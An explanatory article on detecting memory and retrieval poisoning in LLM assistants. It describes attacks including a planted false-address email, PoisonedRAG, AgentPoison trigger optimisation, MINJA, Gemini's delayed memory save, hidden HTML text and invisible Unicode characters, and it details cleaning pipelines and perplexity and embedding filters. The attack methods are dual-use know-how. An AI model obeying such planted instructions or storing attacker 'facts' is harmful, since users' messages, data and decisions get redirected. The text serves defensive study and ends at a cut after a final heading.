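# Automated screening of memory and knowledge-base entries before an AI system stores them

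## What a memory screener checks, and when

Many AI assistants built on large language models keep notes between conversations. An assistant may store that its user prefers short answers, that a deadline has moved to Friday, or that a colleague has a new phone number. Each note is called a memory entry, and the assistant may later place it in its context, the text the model works from when it answers. Many assistants also answer questions using passages retrieved from a collection of documents called a knowledge base.

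Attackers can exploit both an AI system's memory and its knowledge base. Microsoft (2026) defines memory poisoning as what happens when an outsider injects unauthorised instructions or "facts" into an assistant's memory and the assistant then treats them as its user's legitimate preferences. A memory screener is an automated check against this. It examines a candidate entry, which is text that the system proposes to store but has not yet stored, and admits, blocks, cleans or quarantines it.

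### One email, from inbox to misdirected message

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, illustrate an attack they call GhostWriter with an office assistant that reads its user's email and manages the calendar. The attacker only has to send an email announcing that a colleague has a new address. The attacker needs no password, no access to the memory store and no influence over what the user will later ask.

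The assistant processes the message on arrival, without waiting for its user. Depending on its design, it then writes a summary, a set of extracted facts, a record of useful steps or the text word for word. Suppose it extracts one fact, Anna's new address. It tags the entry by content, links it to related entries and stores it. Weeks later, the user asks the assistant to send Anna a draft contract. The system compares the request with the stored entries, using either their tags or embeddings, which are vectors that lie close together when the texts they represent have similar meanings. It correctly matches the request to the entry about Anna's address and places that entry in the model's context, so the assistant sends the contract to the attacker.

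The designers wanted every step in this chain. Colleagues do change addresses, and a genuine announcement would leave an identical entry.

### Four ways into memory

The email could have reached the store by more than one route. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four write channels, distinguished by what starts the write and what decides its content. The last column of the table below applies this scheme to Anna's address.

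| Channel | What starts the write | What decides the content | Anna's address in this channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | An instruction in text that the assistant reads | The instruction itself | The email contains the words "remember that Anna's address is now..." |
| Standing policy | Any content that arrives during a task | The model's judgement of whether the content fits a rule such as "save important information" | The email only announces the change, and the model judges contact details worth keeping |
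| Compaction | A full context window, or the end of a session | The model's summary of the session | The address recurs in several messages and survives into the summary |
| Experience to procedure | A pattern in the assistant's own work, such as a new workflow or a recovery from an error | The model's judgement that the steps are reusable | The assistant stores a routine for sending the weekly report, false address included |

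Dash and colleagues call the explicit command a direct write, because the assistant stores what the text tells it to store. The other channels produce inferred writes, in which the model chooses what to keep. Under a standing policy, the payload (the text an attacker plants in a document or message) only has to resemble something the policy covers, and policies tend to be vague. In compaction, the model treats repetition as a sign of importance, so the attacker can restate one claim in several wordings. The attacker can also pad the text until the session is long enough to trigger compaction.

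Stored procedures carry the most risk per entry because they direct what the assistant does rather than only informing it. Some assistants also revise their procedures after use. If an attacker has planted a step in one, these assistants count each run that finishes without an error as confirmation that the procedure works, and later revisions keep the step and build on it.

Dash and colleagues also report that agents (assistants that act through tools such as email or a web browser) typically store what the model decides to write without validating it first. Write-time screening adds this missing step by checking an entry before the system stores it.

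### Knowledge bases and the early attacks

Somebody uploads files to a knowledge base, or a crawler copies Wikipedia pages and news articles into it, and no model has to decide during a task whether a sentence is worth keeping. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system retrieves passages for a question and gives them to a language model, which then answers the question. The retriever computes an embedding $f_Q(Q)$ for the question and an embedding $f_T(T)$ for each stored text, scores each text by the similarity $S(Q,T) = \mathrm{Sim}(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))$, and gives the model the $k$ highest-scoring texts.

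A knowledge-base screener can check whole documents in bulk, with their sources still recorded, while a memory screener often has only a sentence or two that a model has already rewritten. A poisoned document can mislead everyone who uses the knowledge base, whereas a poisoned entry in a private memory misleads one user.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on the knowledge base. The researchers added five texts for each question they targeted to a collection of about 2.7 million, and on one set of questions the model gave the attacker's chosen answer 97% of the time. Each planted text must rank high enough for the retriever to fetch it and must lead the model to that answer. The attacker must be able to add texts, for instance by editing Wikipedia, but doesn't need to see the collection or have access to the language model.

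*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) planted a few false records of past tasks in an agent's memory or knowledge base, so that the agent retrieved them whenever a request contained a certain trigger phrase. The attacker needs partial write access to the store and, while computing the phrase, access to the internals of an embedding model. The phrase must also appear in the request.

A year later, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) presented MINJA, an attack that needs no write access to the memory, in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*. The attacker sends queries that any user could type, worded so that the agent itself produces and stores a misleading record, for example that one patient's data are now stored under another patient's number. The attack assumes that all users share one memory bank.

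Torres and colleagues object that AgentPoison and MINJA assume impractical attackers who can reach the memory or talk to the victim's agent directly. Dong and colleagues had defended MINJA's shared memory bank as a common design in existing agent frameworks, where pooling records improves performance. The objection seems right for a private assistant, which is why an email is the better running example. MINJA's assumption is more plausible for a hospital system where many users share one memory store.

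### Where a check can sit

A check can work on the source document, on the candidate entry, or on the retrieved set, the group of entries that the system has fetched for a request. A notation from Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, a benchmark that follows poisoned text through five memory systems, helps to show what information is available at each point. After session $t$ the memory becomes

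$$M_t = U(M_{t-1}, \tau_t),$$

where $U$ is the write operation and $\tau_t$ the record of the session, including every email and web page that the assistant read. Before a session begins, the system fetches

$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t),$$

where $\rho$ is the retrieval method and $x_t$ the user's new request. The write formula contains the source but no future request. The retrieval formula contains the request, and the source only so far as the old memory happens to preserve it.

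Checking the source document gives a screener the most raw material, namely the sender, the formatting, any hidden text, and the attacker's own wording. The screener has no access at this point to the model's decision about what to keep, so it must treat every sentence as a possible memory.

A check on a candidate entry has access to the entry's short text, the existing memory and, if the designers provide it, the source. It doesn't have information about how the assistant will later use the entry. For example, a false address stored for Anna does no harm while the user asks only about her holiday dates, but it does a great deal of harm once the assistant has to send her a contract.

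Retrieval-time filtering, which checks stored entries when the system fetches them for a question, has that missing information. It can also compare the fetched texts with one another. TrustRAG, which removes clusters of near-identical passages, and RobustRAG, which answers from each passage separately, both work at this stage. By then, though, the user may have deleted the email, and the entry may contain only "Anna's address is...". Dash and colleagues found no robust mechanism in current systems for tracking where a stored entry came from. Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that the poisoning is over before the harmful action begins, so a detector that examines a single turn cannot observe both.

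The text can change between storage and retrieval. Yang and colleagues inspected a banking run in Graphiti, a memory system that stores whole episodes and a graph of relations extracted from them. The stored episode contained the payload word for word, but the facts the query returned did not include it. A scan of the store would have found the attack, but a scan of the retrieved facts would have missed it.

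Poisoned text can also lead to new poisoned entries. An assistant that acts on a poisoned entry may write a record of what it did, and that record becomes a new candidate entry. A screener that examines only incoming documents would miss it, because its immediate source is the assistant's own work. In A-MEM, a system of linked notes, about 40% of the later sessions that retrieved poisoned text involved these second-generation entries, alone or together with the original.

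### Instructions and false facts

Screeners look for embedded instructions and for false facts, and these call for different evidence.

A standing instruction is a memory that tells the assistant how to behave from now on. Many are legitimate, such as a user's request for every reply to be in French. "Copy all invoices to this address" is phrased the same way but could come from a stranger, so the screener has to check whether the user wrote it.

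For a fact, the screener checks whether it is true. It can't tell from the wording of Anna's announcement, but a company directory might settle it. Knowing the source helps here too, but less, because honest people pass on false information and an attacker can pose as a trustworthy sender.

Dash and colleagues make a related distinction between strong-signal payloads, which contain explicit markers such as "remember" or "from now on", and weak-signal payloads, which read like ordinary content. One strong-signal example is a web page with a command to remember that the user prefers to skip two-factor verification. One weak-signal example is a network document that presents re-entering WiFi credentials at an attacker's site as standard procedure.

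The web page example shows why the two distinctions do not coincide. The page contains a command, but the command is to store a false fact about the user. Once the assistant has extracted the entry, perhaps only "user prefers to skip two-factor verification" remains. A screener that receives only this entry cannot see the command that would have made the page suspicious, so it has to judge what looks like an ordinary preference.

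### Attacks on deployed assistants

It can be hard to establish who is speaking. Embrace The Red's first-hand report, *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, describes an attack on Google's Gemini, which generally did not use its memory tool while processing untrusted text. The researcher got round this by delaying the save until the user replied. Hidden instructions in a document about Albert Einstein made Gemini end its summary with a condition to save certain information if the user typed "yes", "sure" or "no", followed by an invitation to learn more. When the user answered "yes", Gemini stored that he was 102 years old and believed the earth to be flat, and it later used the false age in an answer. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact of the risk as low. Gemini does display a notice when it saves a memory, which gives an attentive user a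 chance to object.

Over 60 days, Microsoft researchers reviewed links to AI assistants in real email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts that 31 companies had used to try to plant promotional memories. The companies had put the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. The figures count attempts, whether or not they worked. Microsoft says effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier in its own Copilot.

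In both cases the write seemed to come from the user, who had typed "yes" in one and clicked a button in the other. A screener that accepts everything from the user's side of the conversation would have accepted both.

Some changes to memory bypass the screener. Cisco demonstrated this on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, which keeps its memory in files on the user's computer. A script that ran while a software package was being installed overwrote those files directly, so the assistant never proposed an entry for a screener to check. Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt, the main instructions given to the model, and maintained that scripts running as the user are entitled to change memories.

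It is unclear how often criminals use memory poisoning. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security firm Conscia, says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that attackers are not yet using it broadly and that most demonstrations come from researchers.

### Counting errors and counting success

A screener can fail by admitting an attack or by blocking something harmless. Suppose it processes 1,000 candidate entries, 50 of which are attacks:

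| | Screener flags | Screener admits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless entries | 19 | 931 | 950 |

The true positive rate is the share of attacks that the screener flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless entries that it flags, here 19 of 950, or 2%. Both rates are needed to judge a screener, since one that flags everything has a perfect true positive rate. The number of false alarms for each caught attack also depends on how rare attacks are. If only 10 entries in 100,000 are attacks, a screener with these rates catches 8 of them and flags about 2,000 harmless entries.

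Studies of attacks usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacks that reach their goal. These rates are easy to misread because the goal differs from study to study.

| Study | What "attack success" counts |
|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Chosen questions to which the model gives the attacker's answer |
| Dong and colleagues | Malicious reasoning steps that the agent produces for a victim's query |
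| Dash and colleagues | Test cases after which the attacker's instruction is in memory |
| Yang and colleagues | Attacker's goals reached in the same session in which the payload arrives |

Dash and colleagues count storage, whereas Zou and colleagues count changed answers. "Retrieval success" also means different things in different papers. Yang and colleagues use it to mean that poisoned text appeared among the retrieved entries. Dash and colleagues use it to mean that a stored entry changed the assistant's behaviour in a later session, and they compute it only over cases where storage succeeded.

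Payloads that reach memory more often don't necessarily change an agent's behaviour more often. On OpenClaw, one of the two agents that Dash and colleagues tested, payloads with an explicit command reached memory in 18% of cases, while payloads that waited for the user to say something like "yes" did so in 68%, almost four times as often. Once stored, however, 44% of the explicit commands changed later behaviour, compared with 14% of the conditional ones. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall success rate of about 8% for explicit payloads and 9% for conditional ones.

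Yang and colleagues measured each stage separately on the same tasks and found large differences between them. They define the storage rate broadly, so it includes rewritten and partial copies of the payload. Behavioural reach is the share of runs in which the assistant carried out the attacker's goal in at least one later session.

| Memory system | Payload stored | Behavioural reach |
|---|---|---|
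| A-MEM | 98.9% | 45.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 14.5% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 38.7% |

Letta stored the payload about as often as A-MEM did, but the payload affected its later behaviour about as much as it affected that of Mem0, which stored far fewer payloads. In a further experiment, the researchers filled each memory with roughly 50 sessions of harmless conversation before the attack, used payloads optimised against the memory system, and mixed tasks from several domains. Letta still stored the payload in 96% of runs, but none of the later tasks had the outcome the attacker wanted. A screener that halved the storage rate in that experiment would therefore have seemed effective without preventing any successful attacks.

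A reported 98% from one study and 60% from another cannot be ranked without knowing what each study counted. Measuring a screener's effect requires running the same payloads against the same memory system with the screener on and then off, and counting the same event both times.

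## Hidden page text and invisible characters

An email can contain text that its recipient never sees. For example, the HTML of what looks like a lunch invitation might include a false new address for Anna, in white letters on a white background. A program that extracts the email's text for a language model collects the hidden text along with the visible text, and the assistant may store the false address.

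The earliest case in *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) dates from March 2023, when the computer scientist Mark Riedl put white text on his own web page and Microsoft's Bing chatbot returned false information about him. Murray also found hidden instructions in theses, blog posts, academic preprints and CVs. Almost all the instructions in CVs were for the model to recommend the candidate.

White text is the best-known method, but a page's author can also hide a sentence by switching off its display, placing it far outside the page, shrinking it to nothing or covering it with an image. HTML comments and metadata never appear on the page. Alt text (a description of an image for people who can't see it) and ARIA labels (which screen readers read aloud) usually don't appear either.

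Hidden text can mislead an AI system without containing an instruction. In *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models*, Li (2026) hid a false claim of a security certification in a Word report and gave the file to eight deployed chat assistants and coding agents. These systems repeated the claim without any warning in 52 of 80 trials. The trials covered only answers in the same session and did not test whether anything reached memory.

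### Characters that leave no mark on the screen

Unicode gives every character a number called a code point, written as U+ followed by hexadecimal digits. Some characters are invisible, such as the zero-width space (U+200B), which marks a place where a line may break. An attacker can put one inside a word so that a keyword filter no longer matches the word but the model still understands it. *SoK* (2026), a taxonomy of prompt-injection attacks, lists this technique under obfuscation. An attacker can also write a message in binary, using two different zero-width characters for 0 and 1. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (2026) tests five frontier models on this encoding and on Unicode tag characters.

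Tag characters (U+E0000 to U+E007F) mirror the letters, digits and punctuation of ordinary English text, but almost no font draws them. Security researchers have documented since 2024 that several frontier models process them as ordinary text and follow instructions written in them, according to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026). Unicode also has 256 variation selectors, which change the appearance of the character before them. *Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (2025) points out that they have no visible effect after an ordinary letter, so an attacker can add a long run of them unnoticed.

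Look-alike letters are visible but misleading. For example, the Cyrillic о (U+043E) and the Latin o (U+006F) look identical in most fonts, but software treats them as different letters.

Web pages preserve invisible characters better than PDFs do. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports that all 130 invisible characters tested survived in blog posts and articles, but at most 20 survived invisibly in a PDF, depending on the font. Copying from the same PDF recovered all 20 in one viewer, 6 in Acrobat Reader and none in Firefox.

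### The cleaning steps in order

Cleaning has to start with the source document, before the assistant reads it, because the model writes the candidate entry in ordinary letters, with no hidden text or invisible characters left to remove. Systems with a separate memory manager have the same problem. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) note in *Hidden in Memory* that such a manager processes the conversation after the assistant has read the hostile content.

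The pipeline first extracts only the visible text by applying the page's style rules, dropping whatever they hide, and discarding comments and metadata. It has to compare text colour with the background, because white text on a dark banner is legible. Alt text is harder to handle, since an assistant may need a chart's description. One option is to keep alt text with a label, so that the assistant can use the description without treating it as a source of memories.

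The next step is to decode the text, because web pages can write a character as an HTML entity, such as `&#x200B;` for the zero-width space, and attackers can wrap whole sentences in encodings such as Base64. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) describes a scanner for text given to AI agents that make payments. The scanner caught instructions containing HTML entities, look-alike characters, zero-width characters or fullwidth letters, but missed those in Base64 or URL encoding. Because one encoding can contain another, the proposed remedy is to decode repeatedly until the text stops changing and to rescan after each pass.

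Unicode normalization then gives equivalent characters a single form. The letter é can be one code point, U+00E9, or a plain e (U+0065) followed by a combining accent (U+0301). Normalization Form C (NFC) splits such characters into their parts, puts the accents in a fixed order and recombines them, so both versions become U+00E9. NFKC does the same and also replaces "compatibility" characters with plain equivalents. For example, it turns the fullwidth Ｚ of East Asian typography into an ordinary Z, and the single-character ligature ﬁ into the letters f and i.

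Normalization leaves most invisible characters in place, so a separate step removes or flags the code points that a policy disallows. The table shows what happens to a harmless string that looks like the name Zoé with a wide Z.

| Step | Code points afterwards |
|---|---|
| As received | U+FF3A, the eight characters `&#x200B;`, U+043E, U+0065, U+0301, U+E0068, U+E0069 |
| Decode the entity | U+FF3A, U+200B, U+043E, U+0065, U+0301, U+E0068, U+E0069 |
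| Apply NFC | U+FF3A, U+200B, U+043E, U+00E9, U+E0068, U+E0069 |
| Apply NFKC | U+005A, U+200B, U+043E, U+00E9, U+E0068, U+E0069 |
| Remove disallowed characters | U+005A, U+043E, U+00E9 |
| Resolve the look-alike | U+005A, U+006F, U+00E9 |

The last two characters received are tag characters that spell "hi". Both forms of normalization leave them and the zero-width space unchanged. The Cyrillic о also survives, because Unicode classes it as a separate letter from the Latin o. Catching it requires a table of confusable characters or a rule against mixing alphabets within a word. Removing invisible characters can bring a letter and its accent together for the first time, so the pipeline should normalize again at the end.

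### Judging the text that the system stores

The screener, the embedding model and the memory store should all receive the same cleaned string. If the screener approves a cleaned copy but the system stores the original, any tag characters enter memory and return to the model's context each time the entry is retrieved. Cleaning only after approval is also unsafe, because the screener may miss a harmful word broken up by zero-width spaces, and removing the spaces then restores the word in the stored entry.

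Invisible characters can also change an entry's embedding, because they change how the model splits the text into tokens. If the system embeds the raw text, an attacker has some influence over which requests retrieve the entry, even though the approved wording looks innocent. User requests need the same normalization as stored entries, because "Zoé" can be encoded in two ways and a search for one may miss the other.

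The original text is still worth keeping as evidence, in a log the assistant cannot retrieve from. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the raw text with the normalized text, raising an alert if normalization removed invisible characters, and recording which code points it removed or changed.

### What blanket removal breaks

Deleting every invisible character would damage ordinary writing in some languages. Persian uses the zero-width non-joiner, U+200C, inside words to stop two letters from connecting, for example after the prefix in the verb for "I want". Several Indic scripts use it and the zero-width joiner, U+200D, to control how consonants combine. The Sinhala spelling of "Sri" in "Sri Lanka" contains a joiner, and without it the letters take a different shape.

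Some emoji depend on the same joiner. The emoji for a woman working in technology is a woman, a joiner and a laptop, and without the joiner it appears as two separate emoji. The flags of England, Scotland and Wales each consist of a black flag followed by tag characters that identify the country, so stripping the tags leaves the same black flag for all three. Japanese text can use variation selectors to specify the exact form of a character in someone's name.

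NFKC can change the meaning of mathematics and code. It turns 2⁸ into 28, and if a program has a table that maps fullwidth digits to ordinary ones, it makes both sides of each entry identical. NFC is therefore safer for storing technical material. The screener can take an NFKC copy as an additional input, but it also needs the NFC string so that the system stores the same text that was screened.

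Narrower rules avoid most of this damage. A screener can allow tag characters only in a valid flag sequence and joiners only between emoji or in scripts that need them. It can also allow at most one variation selector after a character, and only if that character has a registered variant.

Whether the system should remove or flag hidden text or invisible characters depends on how often harmless text triggers the rule. A run of tag characters that spells a sentence has no ordinary use in an email, so the system can quarantine the message. A single stray zero-width space probably came from a web editor, so the system can delete it and log the change. Flagging works badly for hidden text in Office files because so many contain it. Li found hidden text in 7% of 1,000 ordinary Word documents and speaker notes in 71% of presentations. Keeping such text from the model is more practical than sending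 all these files for review, though a user may well want an assistant to read the speaker notes.

### Comparing the rendered page with the extracted text

Visibility rules cover only the hiding methods someone has thought of. A more general check renders the page as a person would see it and compares the result with the extracted text.

PhantomLint, Murray's open-source tool, does this for PDF and HTML. It first searches each block of text for phrases resembling known instructions to language models. When it finds one, it draws the smallest region of the page that holds the block, reads the image with optical character recognition (OCR), and reports any suspicious words missing from the image. It caught the hidden instruction in all 26 of Murray's synthetic test files, and its false positive rate on 3,402 documents was about 0.092%. Searching for phrases first saves time, but it means that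 a hidden sentence stating only Anna's new address would probably never reach the OCR step.

A screener that receives only the text extracted from a PDF can miss most hidden instructions. In *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026), PromptGuard, a classifier for malicious prompts, detected 25% of files with hidden instructions when given only this text. The researchers' own detector also used the file's structure, such as the position and colour of the text. It caught 971 of 973 such files and wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 harmless ones, or 4%. However, all the files were synthetic one-page documents, and no attacker adapted to the detector. A simple word-based classifier also reached a perfect score, apparently by learning markers left in the text by the program that generated the files. The researchers also tested their detector on a family of attacks held out of training, in which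 the initial letters of lines or words spell out a message. It rated the attack as more suspicious than its harmless counterpart in only 42% of pairs, below the 50% expected by chance.

Some PDFs mislead a model without hiding any text. A PDF stores the shapes that a viewer draws separately from the characters that a program extracts, so a page can show an R where the program extracts an A. In *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, Liu and Ming (2026) compiled 25 ways to make the two differ and tried them on seven commercial AI services. On each service, between 12 and 21 of them worked at least once in ten attempts. One extraction tool with built-in safety filters blocked some kinds of hidden text but let through others, along with text whose characters or reading order differed from the page.

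Office files can also store content that differs from what they display. In Li's example, a spreadsheet cell stores 1,000,000 but displays $1,000 because of its number format. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (2026) reports that a defence that only strips invisible text misses most of these mismatches. It also reports that 17.5% of 4,263 ordinary documents contained at least one of the constructions it examined, so their presence alone is weak evidence of an attack.

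Reading every page as an image avoids many of these gaps, but it is slow. In Liu and Ming's tests on academic papers, rendering the pages and running OCR took more than 20 seconds per file, while a scanner that looks for suspicious structures took less than 0.3 seconds. Gemini's web chat appeared to read short PDFs as images. None of the 25 techniques worked on it in files of up to 80 pages, but 21 worked in a 120-page file. Liu and Ming suggest that the service may switch to text extraction on long documents to save money, and the user gets no notice of the change.

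Li's defence, Prism, calculates most of what a person would see from the file's own display rules, which takes about half a millisecond. It draws the page only when those rules don't determine the layout, which takes about 12 seconds per document. Prism recovered what a person would see in all five of Li's attacks and in 28 other test files, and it flagged 5 of 193 harmless documents. In a separate test, the rule-based part missed text half a point high.

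### Measured effect, and the limit of cleaning

Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, measured how cleaning pages affects a model's behaviour. They built a knowledge base of 6,200 social-media-style pages, with versions that carried instructions, and cleaned the pages as they added them. Attack success here is the share of questions for which the model followed a planted instruction in its answer.

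| Where the instruction was | No cleaning | HTML cleaning | Unicode cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden HTML elements | 34.0% | 12.3% | 33.1% |
| Text positioned off the screen | 30.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% |
| Alt text | 27.8% | 11.1% | 27.0% |
| ARIA labels | 9.6% | 9.3% | 9.4% |
| Zero-width characters | 23.2% | 23.0% | 7.8% |

HTML cleaning worked against hidden page text and Unicode cleaning against invisible characters, but each did almost nothing against the other kind of attack, so a pipeline needs both. Using both reduced the share of questions the system could answer by about two percentage points. On 2,350 pages from real websites, attackers who adapted their wording raised their success rate from 12.0% to 15.8% against HTML cleaning and from 19.1% to 22.2% against Unicode cleaning. The models tested were small or fairly old, and newer ones may follow hidden instructions more or less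 often.

Guo and Wei also found that in 49% of the attacks that still succeeded against their defences, the instruction was in the visible body of the page.

A false statement in visible text gives a cleaner even less to remove. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated MINJA's attack, which redirects one patient's number to another, on a hospital-records agent. With GPT-4o-mini, the attack succeeded in 62% of attempts when the memory started empty, but in only about 7% when it already held correct records for the same patient. The planted sentence contains no hidden markup or odd characters. An email that openly states a false address for Anna would likewise pass through every cleaning step unchanged.

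## AgentPoison and filters for statistically unusual text

Some attack text is visible but reads like nonsense because a program chose the words for their effect on a model, regardless of meaning. One such program, run against a hospital-records agent, produced the phrase "tek##) zeb". Nobody would write that in a patient's notes, so a filter might catch it by measuring how unusual the text is.

### How AgentPoison chooses its trigger

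Chen and colleagues designed AgentPoison partly to get past such filters. The agents they attacked store each past task as a request and its solution. When a new request arrives, the agent gives the language model the most similar records as examples. In each record the attacker plants, the request contains the trigger phrase and the solution is the action the attacker wants, such as deleting a patient's data. For a driving agent, the researchers took genuine records in which the car had been right to stop and added only the trigger, so checking the recorded action would have revealed nothing wrong.

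The trigger has to pull in the poisoned records whenever it appears, and leave other requests alone. If $q \oplus x$ is a request $q$ with the trigger $x$ inserted, the attacker solves

$$\min_x \; L_{uni}(x) + \lambda L_{cpt}(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{tar}(x) \le \eta_{tar}, \;\; L_{coh}(x) \le \eta_{coh}.$$

- The uniqueness term $L_{uni}$ falls as triggered requests move away from the clusters that ordinary requests form in embedding space.
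- The compactness term $L_{cpt}$ falls as triggered requests move closer to one another, so that a poisoned record is near all of them.
- The target term $L_{tar}$ falls as the model becomes more likely to take the attacker's action.
- The coherence term $L_{coh}$ falls as the triggered request becomes easier for a small language model, GPT-2, to predict.

The search starts from a phrase that a language model wrote for the agent's task. At each step the program picks one token (a word or piece of a word) at random and uses gradients to estimate which 500 replacements would most improve the first two terms. It samples 100 of these, favouring those that GPT-2 scores as more plausible, and drops any that make the attacker's action less likely, unless that action is already likely enough. It keeps the best and repeats.

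The final trigger for the driving agent was "Be safe and make a discipline", which is close to natural English. The trigger for the hospital agent was "mitchell stadiums".

### Perplexity

The coherence term is the logarithm of perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of $n$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right).$$

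The table works this out for a five-word sentence with made-up probabilities, treating each word as one token.

| Word | Probability given the words before it | $-\ln p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| has | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| a | 0.2 | 1.61 |
| new | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| address | 0.1 | 2.30 |

The last column averages 2.76, so the sentence's perplexity is $e^{2.76}$, or about 16. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely words. If the last word were "stadiums", with a probability of 0.00001, the perplexity would be 100. Perplexity doesn't depend on whether a sentence is true, so this one would score 16 whether or not Anna has moved.

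A filter flags text whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes the version for knowledge bases, in which a language model scores every stored text. A common way to choose the threshold is to score a sample of clean text and take a high percentile of the scores, such as the 99th. At the 99th percentile, the filter wrongly flags about 1% of clean text if later text resembles the sample.

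Averaging over a whole passage hides short stretches of unusual text. Suppose 95 words of a 100-word passage have an average $-\ln p$ of 3, and the other five are a trigger averaging 11.5. The whole passage averages 3.4, which raises its perplexity only from 20 to 31, well within the range of ordinary prose. A windowed filter scores short stretches separately and uses the highest score. A ten-word window containing the trigger would average 7.25, for a perplexity of about 1,400. However, a short window can also score high because it contains an unfamiliar surname, a part number or an email address, which people want an assistant to remember.

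Attackers can exploit the averaging by padding poisoned text with ordinary prose. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026), padding defeated a perplexity threshold that had caught almost all of the poisoned medical passages without it.

### Results on gibberish, smoother triggers and fluent text

The coherence term lowered the average perplexity of triggered requests from 37 to 15 for the driving agent and from 955 to 505 for the hospital agent, but only from 82 to 77 for a question-answering agent. Chen and colleagues tested a perplexity filter against AgentPoison and two other methods of choosing a trigger, GCG and BadChain. GCG searches for tokens that produce the attacker's output, whether or not the tokens are readable, while BadChain uses rare but real words, such as "ethereal conundrum". Attack success is the share of test requests on which the attack had its intended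 final effect. The success rates without the filter come from the main experiment with GPT-3.5.

| Trigger | Driving, no filter | Driving, filter | Questions, no filter | Questions, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 37.8% | 4.6% | 38.4% | 24.0% |
| BadChain | 44.0% | 43.0% | 52.9% | 42.0% |
| AgentPoison | 56.8% | 47.2% | 58.6% | 61.2% |

The filter stopped most of the gibberish on the driving agent but did little against AgentPoison. The slight rise on the question-answering agent is about six of 229 questions and is probably chance. This filter checked the user's incoming request, so the experiment doesn't measure write-time screening. At write time, the same trigger would be inside the stored record, and the rest of the record would dilute it.

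PoisonedRAG's text is even harder to flag because GPT-4 writes most of it. In the version for attackers without access to the retriever, each planted text is the target question followed by a GPT-4 passage. Zou and colleagues found that any perplexity threshold low enough to catch most of these texts also flagged a large share of clean ones. They name cl100k_base as the model they used to calculate perplexity, but it is a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and assigns no probabilities, so it is unclear how they got their scores. Removing exact duplicates did not change the attack's success rate.

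Kumar and Sahaym reached a similar result with GPT-2. They set the threshold at the 99th percentile of clean retrieved passages, and it missed all of PoisonedRAG's own passages for Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. When they generated medical passages themselves from the attack's template, the same kind of threshold missed only 6%. A good result on one set of poisoned text may therefore depend on who wrote it and on the surrounding collection. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) measured the effect on answers after a perplexity filter removed the texts it flagged from the knowledge base. PoisonedRAG still succeeded in 98% or 100% of cases, depending on the filter's setting, compared with 100% without a filter.

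Many of these studies also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless text. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A filter with a high AUROC can still perform badly if its threshold is poorly set. Kumar and Sahaym trained a detector that caught every poisoned medical passage until they padded the passages to normal length with shuffled words. On the padded passages, its AUROC was still 0.95, but it missed 98.6% of them at its preset threshold. Resetting the threshold to allow 5% false positives reduced the misses to 32%.

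### Looking for outliers among embeddings

An embedding-based filter can measure how far a candidate entry lies from the entries already in the store. The simplest version averages the distance to the ten nearest entries. Another uses the Mahalanobis distance,

$$d(e) = \sqrt{(e-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (e-\mu)},$$

where $e$ is the candidate's embedding, $\mu$ the mean of the stored embeddings and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix. Dividing by the covariance means that a step in a direction where the entries vary little counts for more than a step where they vary a lot.

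An entry on a new topic is also far from everything in the store. If a user who has only discussed work mentions a peanut allergy, the resulting entry is an outlier, even though it is one of the most important entries the assistant could have. A false address for Anna would be close to the other contact details, so it would not be an outlier.

*MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) tested both distances on 1,000 synthetic memory entries. The Mahalanobis test flagged every attack, but also 96.4% of harmless entries, because ordinary memories cover so many subjects. On AgentPoison, its AUROC was 0.42, worse than chance. This is surprising because AgentPoison is designed to move triggered requests into an empty region, but Gowda's version started from a passage near the middle of the likely questions, which may explain the result.

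Another approach looks for entries that are too close to likely questions, since a poisoned entry does nothing unless a question retrieves it. A cruder check measures the length of an entry's embedding vector, because an attacker can raise a dot-product similarity by making the vector longer. This check is useless in the many systems that scale all vectors to the same length. The closeness check has a more basic problem, because useful memories also need to be close to the questions they answer. "Anna's address is..." is very close to "What is Anna's address?" whether the address is right or wrong.

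### RAGuard

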